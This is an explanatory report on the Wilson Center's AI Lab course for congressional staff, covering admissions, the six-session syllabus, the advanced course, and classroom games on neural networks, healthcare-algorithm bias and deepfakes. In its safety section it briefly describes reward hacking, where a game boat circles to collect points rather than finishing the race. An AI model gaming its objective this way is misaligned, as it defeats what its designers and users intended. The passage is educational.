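# The Wilson Center's AI course for congressional staff

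## The AI Lab and how a six-week course was organised

The AI Lab was a free introductory course on artificial intelligence for staff of the United States Congress. The Wilson Center, a policy institute in Washington, ran it as a repeating series of six weekly classes, with a new group of up to 25 people each time. The Center later added a parallel series for executive branch staff and, in 2024, an advanced course. The AI Lab was one of a group of short courses called the Technology Labs, or Tech Labs, which Meridian International Center, also in Washington, now runs.

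Congress founded the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, known as the Wilson Center, in 1968 as a living memorial to President Woodrow Wilson, with the task of bringing scholarship and public affairs closer together. It has a nonpartisan mission and both public and private funding. In fiscal year 2023 it had $15 million from Congress and spent about $18.6 million more from other sources, mostly grants, gifts and endowment income, according to the Wilson Center's *Budget Justification for the Fiscal Year 2025* (2024). Because the center depends on Congress for so much of its budget, it has good reason to be useful to offices of both parties, and a course for their staff is a direct way to do that.

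The Science and Technology Innovation Program, which studies how new technologies affect international relations, was in charge. Its first course for congressional staff, on cybersecurity, began in January 2016 and soon had a waiting list, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Think tank to school Hill staffers on cyber* (2016). Jane Harman, a former member of the House who then directed the Center, proposed the course after a similar programme on foreign policy had drawn interest on Capitol Hill. Meg King, who ran it, thought that staff found the subject frightening because they might not know how the technology worked. "It's that scary factor that we are trying to remove," King told the reporter. King had been a senior aide on a House homeland security subcommittee until 2011 and founded the Tech Labs, according to the Wilson Center's staff biography, *Meg King*.

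Members of Congress rely on their staff for advice on many subjects, many of which now involve AI. In making its case for the course, the Wilson Center argued on its 2024 programme page, *Artificial Intelligence Lab*, that staff met questions about AI every day in fields "from finance to defense, education to health". On that view, training one technology specialist per office would not be enough, because the aide who handles banking or hospitals also needs to know roughly what a machine-learning system is.

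### When the course began

The Center does not appear to have published a launch date. The earliest firm evidence of the course is in the Wilson Center's *A Year of Insight and Impact* (2018), the annual report for October 2017 to September 2018, which lists "Congressional Cybersecurity and AI Labs" among the Center's training for Hill staff. In a press release of June 1, 2020, the Wilson Center (2020) announced its sixth series on AI, the first to meet online. If the first of the six fell within the year that the 2018 report covers, the Center was running two or three a year.

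*Eleonore Pauwels*, a biography from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, uses "AI Lab" to mean the Anticipatory Intelligence Lab, an earlier research effort that Pauwels directed in the same Wilson Center department. The shared name can mislead anyone searching for the course's beginnings.

### Getting a place

Staff had to apply, and the Center warned that entry was competitive. Applicants answered a set of written questions and could add a letter of recommendation from their member of Congress, chief of staff or another supervisor. Under the Wilson Center's *Artificial Intelligence Lab FAQ*, applicants who had already sent a letter for the cybersecurity or foreign policy course did not need a new one. These rules suggest the organisers knew how hard it is to get a member to sign anything that is not urgent.

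The Center wanted mid- to senior-level staff, but it also considered junior staff who were "exceptional rising leaders" and people who staffed other policymakers. It strongly preferred people working on the Hill, including fellows and executive-branch employees on loan to a congressional office. Choosing experienced staff makes sense if the aim is to affect decisions soon, since a legislative director works more directly on bills than an assistant who answers the mail. The drawback is that junior staff, who may have more years in government ahead of them, mostly had to wait.

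Applicants did not need to handle AI in their office. The organisers welcomed people with limited experience who hoped to work on it, and by 2025 the Wilson Center was inviting all staff on its Tech Labs page, "even if technology is not your current focus". But applicants were also supposed to understand the legislative process well and to "aspire to a career shaping national security policy". A health aide with no such ambition could wonder whether the course was for them, even though the Center's own argument for it named health as a field where AI mattered.

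Each series was free and limited to 25 people. Applicants who were not admitted, or who could not meet the attendance rule once admitted, could apply again.

The Center promised decisions no later than two weeks before the first class. Applications for the summer 2025 congressional series were due by May 2, exactly two weeks before the first class on May 16. Applications for the advanced executive-branch series in fall 2024 closed only eleven days before the first class, so anyone who applied at the end could not have received the promised notice. The organisers either read applications as they arrived or sometimes gave less notice than promised. In both series, someone who applied on the closing date had at most two weeks to get a supervisor's approval for several Friday afternoons away.

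### Twelve hours on Fridays

Classes met on Fridays from 2 to 4 p.m., each led by an outside expert. The organisers considered a hands-on computer exercise a critical part of the course. Subjects ranged from the basics of machine learning to national security and China.

The six-week course had six classes, not always in consecutive weeks. The summer 2020 series ran from June 12 to July 24, with a break for the July 4 holiday. The Center planned the summer 2025 congressional series with three Fridays off, so the last class would be eight weeks after the first.

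The course had six two-hour classes, and participants had to attend at least five to join the alumni network. Someone who missed two did not qualify, despite having spent eight hours of working time in class. Such a strict rule is practical for a group of 25, because if a third of the seats were empty by the fourth week, the exercises and discussion would suffer, and the Center would have turned away applicants who could have used those seats.

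By 2025 a networking event followed every class. Participants could discuss the week's material outside the classroom, compare it with their current work and get to know one another. The Center considered these events an important part of the course, and they were in addition to the 12 hours.

### What alumni received, and the executive-branch series

Alumni could attend private briefings, workshops, study trips and high-level roundtables. During the series, they could also consult the Center's scholars in residence, about 150 a year. From the summer of 2024, the Center also offered an Advanced AI Lab of six more classes, open only to people who had come through the AI Lab, according to the Wilson Center's *Artificial Intelligence Lab* page of early 2025. This in effect made the fifth class of the first course an entry requirement for the second. The two courses together came to 24 hours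 of class.

The series for executive-branch staff was running by the fall of 2022. Its invitation, the Wilson Center's *Executive Branch AI Lab* (2022), offered mid- and senior-level staff the same format of six free Friday sessions from 2 to 4 p.m., at that time online. The organisers later said they separated the two branches because of their "different learning needs and perspectives", but the topics they announced for the two series in the summer of 2025 were identical, week by week. The separation may have mattered more for the conversation than for the syllabus, because Congress oversees the agencies and sets their budgets, and an agency official might speak less freely about a failing system in front of an appropriations aide.

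The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, admitted congressional and executive staff to the same course in early 2024. ITIF's *Tech Policy 202 Winter 2024 Educational Seminar Series* (2024) was otherwise very similar to the AI Lab. It was free, had six classes, and gave a certificate to those who attended five.

### The design beside two other courses

Two courses from 2026 differ more from the AI Lab. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI brings congressional staff to its California campus for three full days, and its *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out the agenda. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, runs a six-week evening programme called the *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*.

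| | AI Lab | Stanford boot camp | R Street fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Timetable** | Six Fridays, 2–4 p.m. | Three consecutive days | Six Thursdays, 6–8 p.m. |
| **Scheduled time** | 12 hours of class | 15.5 hours of sessions, plus site visits and evening talks | 12 hours, including a reception each week |
| **Place** | Washington or online | Stanford, California | Near the Capitol |
| **Speakers** | Outside experts from the public, private and non-profit sectors | Stanford scholars, with industry and civil society figures | R Street's experts |
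| **Stated outlook** | Nonpartisan | "Human-centered" AI | Nonpartisan, "market-oriented" |

Stanford fits more teaching into three days than the Wilson Center did into six weeks, and staff on campus can't be called away for an hour to a hearing in Washington. They can also visit a robotics centre and a national laboratory. But they have to travel and miss three working days in a row. Weekly classes let staff stay at work, and they can ask an expert on Friday about a question that came up in a Tuesday meeting. However, any change in the congressional calendar can disrupt weekly classes, which is why the attendance rule mattered so much. Aides whose offices could never spare three days could only take the weekly course.

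The AI Lab's size was not unusual. Stanford expected more than two dozen staffers in 2024, while Johns Hopkins University met about 50 in Washington, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Boot Camps Offer to Help Congress Navigate New Technology* (2024). A group of 25 is small enough for discussion, and one participant quoted in the Center's 2020 press release praised "the right amount of people." The comment fits the course's design, but it is weak evidence because the Center chose which comments to include. The drawback of a group this small is that it reaches few offices. Congress has 535 voting members, so even if all 25 participants came from different members' offices, one series would train someone from fewer than one in twenty offices.

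The Center also wanted participants from both parties, and told applicants in 2025, "There are no aisles in our classrooms." The Wilson Center's *A Year of Insight and Impact* (2019), the annual report for fiscal year 2019, lists 552 Democrats, 497 Republicans and 12 independents among participants. These figures broadly support the claim, but they also include the foreign policy fellowship and the cybersecurity course, so they don't show how evenly any one AI Lab class was divided.

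The Center kept its classes off the record, which makes a mixed class easier to run, and even withheld the surnames of participants it quoted. An aide can admit to not knowing what a neural network is, or question their own member's position, without worrying that it will appear in print. R Street's sessions are off the record too. But the policy also protects speakers, and some of the AI Lab's came from the private sector. If an expert from a technology company used a class to argue against regulating that company, nobody outside the room could tell.

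R Street deals with part of this problem by announcing its outlook in advance. It promises discussion of competition, consumer choice and the "pitfalls of picking winners and losers", so staffers who sign up know what kind of argument to expect and can allow for it. They will hear less from people who think the market is the problem. The Wilson Center relied instead on a range of experts from different sectors over six weeks. This is the better design for an introduction if the organisers chose speakers who really disagreed, but the off-the-record rule makes that hard for outsiders to check.

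### How many people took part

By the Wilson Center's count, more than 1,200 government staff took part in the Tech Labs between 2016 and the spring of 2025. This total covers both branches of government and all the Tech Labs, including cybersecurity, not just the AI Lab. At 25 people a series, it would amount to about 48 full series in nine years, or roughly five a year.

The Wilson Center's *Budget Justifications for the Fiscal Year 2024* (2023) lists more than 800 alumni of the Labs, and the Center's report to Congress a year later lists more than 1,000. The Center defined an alumnus as someone who had attended at least five classes. The 2025 figure, more than 1,200, is for people who had "taken part", which may include people who dropped out, so it may not continue the same count. The 2019 annual report also gives a figure of more than 1,200, but for graduates of all the Center's congressional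 courses, including the foreign policy fellowship, which is not one of the Tech Labs.

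## What the six sessions taught

The six classes began with how AI works, went on to its problems and its role in national security, and finished with new research and applications. The organisers changed the syllabus several times. In June 2020 the Wilson Center advertised five questions instead of class titles (Wilson Center 2020). By 2024 it listed a title for each of the six weeks, in order. It changed some of these titles for summer 2025, and Meridian International Center advertised another version of the syllabus to US government staff for summer 2026.

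The numbers in the table give the week of each class. The 2020 and 2026 announcements did not assign topics to weeks.

| Subject | Summer 2020 | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Basics** | What is machine learning? How do neural networks work? | 1. Artificial Intelligence (AI) 101 | 1. AI 101 | Introduction to AI foundations |
| **Bias** | | 2. Bias, Transparency, and Fairness in AI Systems | | |
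| **Practical work** | | 3. Hands-on Workshop in Data Science and Machine Learning | 2. Hands-on in ML and Use-Cases | Hands-on workshops |
| **Governance** | | | 3. Computational Governance | |
| **Security** | What will AI mean for national security? | 4. National Security, AI, and Innovation | 4. National Security, AI & Innovation | AI's role in national security |
| **Countries and companies** | Who are the main players in AI? | 5. China and AI | 5. China and AI | Chinese AI development |
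| **Applications** | What are the current and future applications of autonomous intelligent systems? | 6. AI 102: Applications and Use Cases | 6. AI 102: Emerging Research and Applications | Emerging research and applications |
| **Computing** | | | | Compute infrastructure |

The Wilson Center had added bias and China to the advertised topics by the fall of 2022, when it invited executive-branch staff to apply. The course's page listed the five questions from 2020 alongside the newer titles until at least early 2025.

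### AI 101

The course accepted staff with little experience of AI, so the first class started with the basics. In machine learning, a program derives a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. To build a spam filter, for instance, developers collect thousands of emails that people have labelled, and the software adjusts its internal numbers until its labels mostly match the ones people gave. Neural networks are one family of programs that learn this way.

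Much of the later material depends on the idea that a system's behaviour comes from its examples. Poor examples can therefore make the system unfair, and a situation unlike any of them can make it fail.

Aides also need to know the basics of AI to read a bill. In December 2020 the Center held a panel of congressional staff, including graduates of the Tech Labs. The Center's *A Critical Non-Partisan Policy Concern* describes the panelists' call for common standards, which might start with "agreeing on definitions". Senators Rob Portman and Martin Heinrich had already helped write a definition of "explainable AI" into law. Definitions determine which systems a law covers, and an aide who can't tell machine learning from ordinary software may not notice that a draft's definition is broad enough to include spreadsheet software.

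Congress has some specialists for this work. Wagstaff (2026), a computer scientist who worked in the Senate on a science fellowship, says the job included technical analysis of proposed AI legislation. But that fellowship's AI group for 2023–2024 had only six members, so most offices had to rely on what their own staff knew.

### Bias, transparency and fairness

In 2024 the class on bias came second, before the workshop. That order can work because the subject needs little mathematics. Anyone who knows that a system learns from past records can see how it might repeat past discrimination.

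The Wilson Center's *Request for Quote* (2023) invited designers to bid for a classroom exercise on bias. Participants were to learn that bias can enter a system through its training data and through the policies and practices of the institutions that commission, build and use it. The Center noted that most discussion of bias was about data and asked the designers to cover the wider causes too.

*Prepared Testimony of Meg King* (King, 2021) includes an example of both. King told a House task force that the risks of AI were "more subtle than a dystopic future populated by robot overlords," then described a worker who loses a job during the pandemic and cannot get unemployment benefits because of incorrect data. The worker falls behind on rent, and the landlord sues. The lawsuit fails because of a federal moratorium, but it enters the public record, and other landlords may then reject the worker.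 The worker also sees advertisements for lower-paid jobs, and the late rent makes it harder to get a loan for a car to commute to one of them.

Only the first step in this story requires incorrect data. The lawsuit and the late rent really happened, and the later harm comes from using those records without their context. Correcting the data would not be enough, so an aide would also have to ask how a bank or landlord uses the records.

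On the 2020 panel, Dahlia Sokolov, who directed the staff of a House science subcommittee, wanted work on the "front end" to prevent bias and laws against later misuse. Panelists also discussed bias in facial recognition and a larger role for the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Stanford's course for congressional staff takes up a similar subject just as early, and its second session in August 2026 was an hour on data "and Its Perils", according to Stanford HAI.

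### The hands-on workshop

The workshop was the third session in 2024 and the second in 2025. King told the task force that participants in the AI Lab used a toy model of a supply chain to predict whether a package would arrive on time. They looked at how changing variables such as the product's weight and the month of purchase could improve the prediction. King did not say which class included this exercise, but it fits the workshop's title well.

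The exercise was also meant to teach why accuracy matters. Suppose that 95 of every 100 packages arrive on time. A model that predicts "on time" for every package is right 95% of the time but never identifies a late one. If an agency reports that its fraud-detection system is 95% accurate, an aide who understands this problem will ask how much fraud the system misses and how many honest people it flags.

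Participants also saw AI succeed and fail. They used a language model to produce what King called the first AI-drafted legislation. In another demonstration, an image generator turned a picture into a distorted monster instead of a human. King suggested that policymakers ask why developers built a system, what outcomes they intended, how it can fail, and how people can report and correct its errors.

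### Computational governance

In the summer 2025 list, a new class called "Computational Governance" replaced the one on bias, but in a different week. The workshop moved up to second, and the new class came third.

The Wilson Center still listed the bias class on the AI Lab's page while applications were open for the spring advanced course, until March 7, 2025. The new title appeared on the Tech Labs page while summer applications were open, between March 31 and May 2. That page has no description of the class and no reason for the change.

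The new title could mean governing computing, for example by controlling who can buy advanced chips, or using computers to govern, as when an agency lets software decide benefit claims. Bias would be an obvious topic for a class on the second. So although bias no longer had a class named after it, the course may still have covered it.

One clear advantage of the 2025 order is that participants worked with a model before they discussed governance. The 2024 class discussed bias first and did the practical work a week later.

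### National security and China

The Wilson Center wanted the fourth class to be a two-hour presentation on the intersection of AI, national security and innovation, with a reading list, according to *AI Lab Session Leader*, its advertisement for a teacher.

By then participants knew enough to ask how military systems might fail. King explained that an image-recognition system may miss a stop sign that is upside down or has tape on it. Failures become more likely when several models work together. An aide on a defence committee could ask whether the Pentagon had tested a system on damaged or disguised objects, and what happens when one model's error feeds into another.

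Much of this knowledge is useful for work on the annual defence bill. The Wilson Center reported that the 2021 bill included several AI measures, including one that created a national research and development initiative. Panelists also discussed testing military recruits for AI or computing skills. Sean Duggan, a military aide to Senator Heinrich, worried that technology companies might not trust the Pentagon because they did not know where their work would end up. That problem concerns innovation as much as national security, which may be why the class covered both.

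China is the only foreign country named in the four lists. In 2020 the Center had asked more generally who the main players were. The class served staff who worked on trade and competition, and the 2020 panel discussed both. Panelists feared that the United States could fall behind China because it had no overall AI strategy for defence. Sam Mulopulos, an adviser to Senator Portman, expected Congress to debate American competitiveness when it renewed the president's authority to negotiate trade deals.

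Placing the class on China after the technical classes should help participants judge claims about Chinese progress. Chinese systems fail too, and King mentioned a popular Chinese meme about a facial recognition system that accused a woman of jaywalking because her face was in an advertisement on a passing bus.

Surprisingly, none of the titles mentions Europe. In 2021 King told the task force to pay close attention to the European Commission's ethics guidelines and described European plans to ban the most dangerous uses of AI. Staff writing rules for American companies need to know which rules those companies already follow abroad. The class on bias or governance may have covered European rules, but none of the lists mentions them.

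### AI 102 and compute infrastructure

The last class returned to the technology. In 2024 it covered applications and use cases. In 2025 "use cases" moved to the workshop, and AI 102 added "emerging research". This was a sensible way to end, because after several weeks on limits and risks, staff could look at a new application more critically than in the first week. It was also the easiest class to update without rewriting the others. A health or finance aide could use it to anticipate what agencies and companies would soon propose.

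The 2026 list includes compute infrastructure, the chips and data centres that AI runs on. Congressional staff had been discussing it since at least 2020. Mike Richards, deputy chief of staff to Representative Pete Olson, told the Center's panel that the federal government had to use private computers for much of its research. The 2021 defence bill also included a measure towards a national cloud, where scientists and students could use computers and data.

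Neither bias nor computational governance is on the 2026 list, but the list may be incomplete because Meridian International Center introduced its topics with the word "including".

### The Advanced AI Lab

In 2024 the Wilson Center planned two pilots of the advanced course for its alumni, one for congressional staff starting on June 28 and one for the executive branch in the fall. It later moved the first pilot to July 12 and opened it to both branches. Evidently, staff who knew the basics did not need the usual separation by branch.

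The 2024 announcements gave dates but no topics. For the spring of 2025 the Wilson Center listed six, in this order:

1. AI Development and the Frontier
2. AI Safety + Security
3. AI + Open Source
4. AI + Science
5. AI + Cybersecurity
6. Deepfakes: Risks and Responses

An application form from the Wilson Center has nearly the same list, but calls the last subject "Deepfakes, Disinformation, and Democracy".

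The "frontier" means the most capable AI models and the work of building them. It is a natural first class because the next two subjects depend on what those models can do. AI safety is about preventing systems from causing harm, including harm their developers never intended. Open source raises a difficult choice for legislators. When a company publishes a model for anyone to download, outside researchers can study it and small firms can build on it, but the company can't take it back if it turns out to be dangerous. Knowing what models can do also helps with the later classes, since a model that can find flaws in software is useful to both attackers and defenders.

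The introductory course gave staff enough background to follow these arguments, and the advanced course could ask them to choose between possible responses. The clearest evidence is in the Wilson Center's *Request for Quote* (2024), for an exercise on deepfakes, which are false audio or video of people or events made with AI. Other organisations had already made games about spotting deepfakes, but the Center wanted participants to compare proposed remedies and, most importantly, to understand the limits of what anyone can do. This was a good choice for legislative staff, who need to know whether a remedy would work before they write it into a bill. The lesson should also last longer than one in spotting fakes, which becomes less useful as the fakes improve.

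The advanced course has since changed too. Participants now test AI models on real-world scenarios, according to Meridian International Center's *The Meridian Tech Labs*. For fall 2026, Meridian added economic impacts to the course and did not mention open source. It also admitted people who could show they had trained in AI elsewhere.

### Depth, safety and a syllabus that ages

Two hours is short for a subject as large as China or national security, especially when the class includes an exercise. An aide can learn the main terms and arguments in that time, and perhaps how to recognise a weak claim, but not enough to draft a law alone. Short sessions are normal in courses of this kind. Stanford's first two in 2026 lasted an hour each, and Meridian's Monday classes that summer ran for two and a half hours.

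Leaving AI safety to the advanced course is harder to defend. Many participants would never take that course, and safety isn't on any of the introductory topic lists. Some safety material may still have come up. In 2021 King explained reward hacking, in which a system meets the goal its designers set without doing what they wanted. One example was a boat in a computer game that went in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. King also quoted a paper on the problem by one of the Center's machine-learning experts. The boat example takes almost no technical background to understand, so beginners could have had a class on the subject.

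The argument for teaching safety later is that safety debates often concern frontier models, which are easier to understand once staff know how developers build them. But Meridian International Center has since announced a two-day course for diplomats, planned for fall 2026, that would cover AI fundamentals and AI safety together. If diplomats can start learning about safety within two days, congressional staff could do so within six weeks.

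Parts of the syllabus also age quickly, though the lesson about accuracy and late packages does not. AI-drafted legislation was a striking demonstration in 2021, but now anyone with a chatbot can draft a bill. A class on the main companies needs revision every year.

The organisers concentrated on lasting material. "Our focus is not on keeping up with the newest innovations," the Wilson Center told applicants in 2025. It wanted to "demystify" the technology, and Meridian International Center (2025) kept that aim when it welcomed the Tech Labs. Meridian later added that the programme did not train staff to use AI. This is the right priority for 12 hours of teaching, because instructions for a specific product may soon be out of date.

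Meridian also argued that technical knowledge helps participants avoid ideological divides. That is plausible for a class on neural networks but less so for the whole syllabus, because people can agree on how a model works and still disagree about whether bias, China or safety deserves one of the six weeks.

Meridian International Center offers alumni monthly updates on newer developments. This allows the classes to concentrate on the basics, but staff who never complete the course have to keep up on their own.

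## Three classroom exercises on neural networks, bias and deepfakes

The Wilson Center made three short exercises for its AI classes and put them on its public website. In *Navigating Neural Networks*, players try out a program that distinguishes dogs from muffins. *AI's Anatomy* is about racial bias in a healthcare algorithm, and *The Deepfake Files* is about ways to counter false audio and video.

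### What the Center asked designers for

The Wilson Center set out the format in March 2023, when it invited bids for the exercise on bias. The exercise had to run in a web browser, because the classes met on Zoom, and take 15 to 20 minutes of a two-hour class. The lecturer would discuss it with participants before and after they played. The Center used the same format a year later for the exercise on deepfakes.

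A designer can simplify a study to fit a 20-minute exercise if a lecturer then explains what the exercise left out. But a class that is running late may cut that discussion first.

Some of the 2023 requirements fit the purpose poorly. The Center wanted the exercise to convey "a positive and futuristic feeling", which seems wrong for a lesson on discrimination. It also wanted the exercise to appeal to people with technical expertise, although the AI Lab admitted beginners. In 2024 the Wilson Center asked for a story that "non-technical users" could follow. It also took charge of the content, so its staff would interview experts and the contractor would turn the findings into a game. Both contracts specified a finished product that needed no maintenance. This saves money, but it suits neural networks better than deepfakes, where the remedies keep changing.

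Elizabeth Newbury, who directed the Center's Serious Games Initiative, handled the bids for both. In a 2023 Marketplace interview, *At the Federal Games Guild, video games and public policy play together*, she bet that more people would play a policy game than read a 25-page brief. That is a good reason to put games on a public website, but a weaker one for using them in class, where 25 people have already set aside two hours. A classroom exercise has to teach something that the lecturer could not explain as well in the same 20 minutes.

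### Navigating Neural Networks

Players begin with a quiz in which they decide whether each of five pictures shows a dog or a blueberry muffin. This is harder than it sounds because a small tan dog's eyes and nose can look like blueberries. Most people can do it without being able to say how, which makes it a good task for a program that learns from examples.

Next, players see how a neural network handles the same task. Its inputs are numbers, which for a picture could be the brightness of each pixel. The Wilson Center's *Navigating Neural Networks* explains that these inputs pass through one or more hidden layers of neurons and come out as a single probability, here the chance that the picture is a dog. Each neuron is a small calculation that combines the values from the previous layer into one value, and a weight on each connection sets how much each value counts.

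Take an invented neuron with two inputs, 0.9 and 0.4, and weights of 2 and −2. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results:

0.9 × 2 + 0.4 × (−2) = 1.8 − 0.8 = 1.0

A function then turns this sum into a number between 0 and 1. A common choice is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z is the sum and e is about 2.718. When z is 1, the result is about 0.73. If this neuron is the last in the network, the network's estimated chance of a dog is 73%.

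Suppose the picture shows a muffin, so the right answer is 0. The training software changes the weights to reduce the error. If it lowers them to 1.5 and −2.2, the sum falls to 0.47 and the output to about 0.62. The output still indicates "dog", but less strongly. Training repeats these small corrections over many pictures, and a large network has billions of weights instead of two.

Players can switch between three networks of increasing complexity and set the level of training to low, medium or high. They then choose a picture and see whether the network gets it right. The exercise does better than a lecture here because players can change one setting at a time and watch the result. The Center tells them that a network with more components can typically be more discerning. That is true, but a large network trained on too few pictures can also memorise them and fail on new ones.

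Developers check for this with testing data, which are examples not used in training. According to the Center, developers then adjust the network further based on the results. But if they do this many times with the same test pictures, the network's score on those pictures will overstate its accuracy on new ones. Careful developers keep another set of examples for a final check. When an agency cites an accuracy figure, an aide could ask whether the developers had already used the test data to improve the system.

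### What 58% accuracy means

At one setting, players see that the network is "58% accurate" and that this is better than choosing at random. If half the test pictures are dogs, someone flipping a coin would get about 50% right. The network still gets 42 of every hundred pictures wrong, and a player who picks one of those sees the word "incorrect".

The size of the test matters too. With 100 pictures, guessing by coin flip would get 58 or more right about one time in fifteen, so the network might have learned nothing. With 1,000 pictures, guessing would almost never get 580 right. The 50% baseline also depends on an even mix of dogs and muffins, as participants would have learned from the workshop's example of late packages.

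Many staff now encounter AI mainly through chatbots, and an image classifier explains only part of how a chatbot works. The arithmetic inside the neurons is similar, but a classifier chooses between two answers, while the language model behind a chatbot calculates a probability for each of many thousands of possible next words or pieces of words. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Developers don't need people to label most of the training text, because the next word in each document serves as the right answer.

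Accuracy is also harder to define for text. A picture shows either a dog or a muffin, but a bill can have many good summaries, and a fluent one may describe a clause that isn't in the bill. The muffin exercise doesn't prepare players for that, so a lecturer would have to cover it separately.

### The study behind *AI's Anatomy*

*AI's Anatomy* is based on *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, a 2019 study in *Science* by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues. The study examined an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, which included more attention from nurses and more appointments. Places in these care programmes are expensive, so hospitals want to give them to the patients with the greatest need.

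The researchers examined a large academic hospital's records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The algorithm's developers had deliberately left race out of its inputs.

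The problem was the label, the outcome that developers train a model to predict. The developers wanted to find patients with high health needs but trained the algorithm to predict health costs. It predicted costs well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But hospitals and insurers spent about $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. The researchers suggested that the spending gap came from barriers such as transport, work and childcare, as well as distrust and discrimination in the health system.

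To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those automatically identified for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That figure measures the gap, not the performance of a new algorithm. To test a practical remedy, the researchers trained three models the same way, without race as an input, and changed only the label. The table shows each model's results for the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

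| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total costs** | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| **Avoidable costs** (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| **Active chronic conditions** | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. But that group accounted for less of the total spending, which matters to an insurer whose main aim is to save money. The choice of label is therefore partly a decision about the programme's purpose.

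The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a label that combined health with cost, one measure of the bias fell by 84%. Doctors had corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose patients at random within each band of scores. An aide should therefore be wary of a bill that relies on "human review" to fix a biased score.

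### Voting on the wrong part of the model

In the game, up to six players try to retrain a fictional healthcare model accused of racial bias so that it sorts patients correctly into a high-risk programme. B3TA, a robot with several arms, represents the model and hosts the game. According to FableVision, the studio that made the game with the Center, players vote over three rounds on the importance of eight categories: the patient's age, sex and race, existing illnesses and medicines, type of insurance, number of visits, and yearly cost of care. A class of 25 would need at least five groups.

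Voting makes players argue, which suits congressional staff because they negotiate for a living. It also meets one of the Center's aims from 2023, which was for participants to understand that people make the choices behind a machine. But players vote on how much each of eight categories describing patients should count, while the real algorithm's main fault was in what its developers had built it to predict. The researchers reduced the bias without changing the inputs.

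Voting on inputs can still reveal part of the problem. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, used synthetic data released by Obermeyer's team that resembled the original records. They kept future cost as the label and compared a model that used every available input, including past costs and demographic details, with one that used only current health. The model with less information selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year. It also selected more Black patients, whatever the number of places in the programme.

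Past spending reflects access to care as well as illness. Two patients may have the same diagnoses, but one lives near a good hospital and sees specialists often. That patient's past bills help predict high future bills, but they don't show a greater need. Without the bills, the model has to rely more on the diagnoses. Players who vote to make annual health cost less important could therefore improve the result for a sound reason.

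The same problem arises in criminal justice. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe two people with equal arrest records, one of whom is from a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person may have committed fewer offences, because each offence was more likely to lead to an arrest. A model that uses the neighbourhood may therefore predict arrests better but crime worse.

Even so, players could easily learn the wrong lesson. Someone who wins by voting down cost may conclude that removing bad inputs fixes bias, and a legislator who believes this might simply ban the use of race. The real algorithm was biased even though its developers had excluded race. Another vote, on whether the model should predict cost, emergency visits or chronic illness, would have let players make the central decision.

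*Survival of the Best Fit*, one of the games that the Center gave bidders as a model in 2023, comes closer to this. Players hire people for a company, and the game uses their decisions to train a hiring algorithm. The Center explained on its technology blog that the algorithm then amplifies the players' biases by hiring much faster than they could. The players' past choices are the label, so players can see how a poor label does damage. But the game is about prejudice in hiring, and the fault in using cost to measure health was harder to notice because cost looked like a reasonable measure.

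FableVision designed *AI's Anatomy* to accompany a lecture on the 2019 study. A good lecturer could correct the game's emphasis in a few minutes, but anyone who plays it alone on the public website doesn't have that help.

### The research for *The Deepfake Files*

The Center did more original research for its deepfake exercise. Newbury and a colleague, Kara Struckman, interviewed 17 experts from universities, non-profit groups, industry and government for about half an hour each. They asked everyone the same open-ended questions, such as which solutions worked best and what people misunderstood, then followed up on the answers. *The Deepfake Files*, a Wilson Center page on the game's methods, says the team also reviewed research papers and news coverage.

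The interviews were anonymous, so experts could criticise a remedy that their employers sold or supported, but readers can't check who the experts were. Most were based in the United States, and the team found some of them through recommendations from others, which can produce a group who already agree.

The game takes place in a 1980s office, where players work for the Content Authority Tracking Team, or CAT, run by a cat. Alone or in a group, they sort methods of identifying and countering deepfakes and judge how well each works. They discuss watermarks, detection tools and forensics, and the cat reviews their decisions at the end, according to FableVision's *The Deepfake Files*. Sorting and judging methods suits this subject better than voting suits the healthcare study, because the Center wanted staff to practise comparing imperfect remedies.

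### Watermarks, provenance, detection and forensics

A watermark is a mark in a picture, recording or text that shows whether AI made it. It can be visible, like a logo, or hidden in small changes that only software can find. *Make Your Mark (On "Deepfakes")*, a 2025 paper by Binder and Newbury based on the interviews, lists the strengths of watermarks: they are easy to understand, companies can add them on a large scale, and the tools already exist.

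Watermarks have serious weaknesses. Visible ones are easy to remove, and a determined person can remove hidden ones too. There is no common standard, so a detector for one company's marks may miss another's. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, took a screenshot of a picture they had made with Meta's AI, and a detector failed to recognise the screenshot as AI-made. A watermark also may not show how much AI changed, so a photograph with red eyes corrected could carry the same label as an entirely invented scene.

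A provenance record is a history attached to a file that covers its creation and later changes. It can therefore expose some deception that doesn't involve AI. Binder and Newbury give the example of a real video of Nancy Pelosi that someone slowed down to make her appear drunk. A watermark for AI content would not help there, but a provenance record could show the edit. Adoption is difficult because cameras, editing software and social media companies all have to support the same system. People can also tamper with the record, though that takes more skill than removing a watermark.

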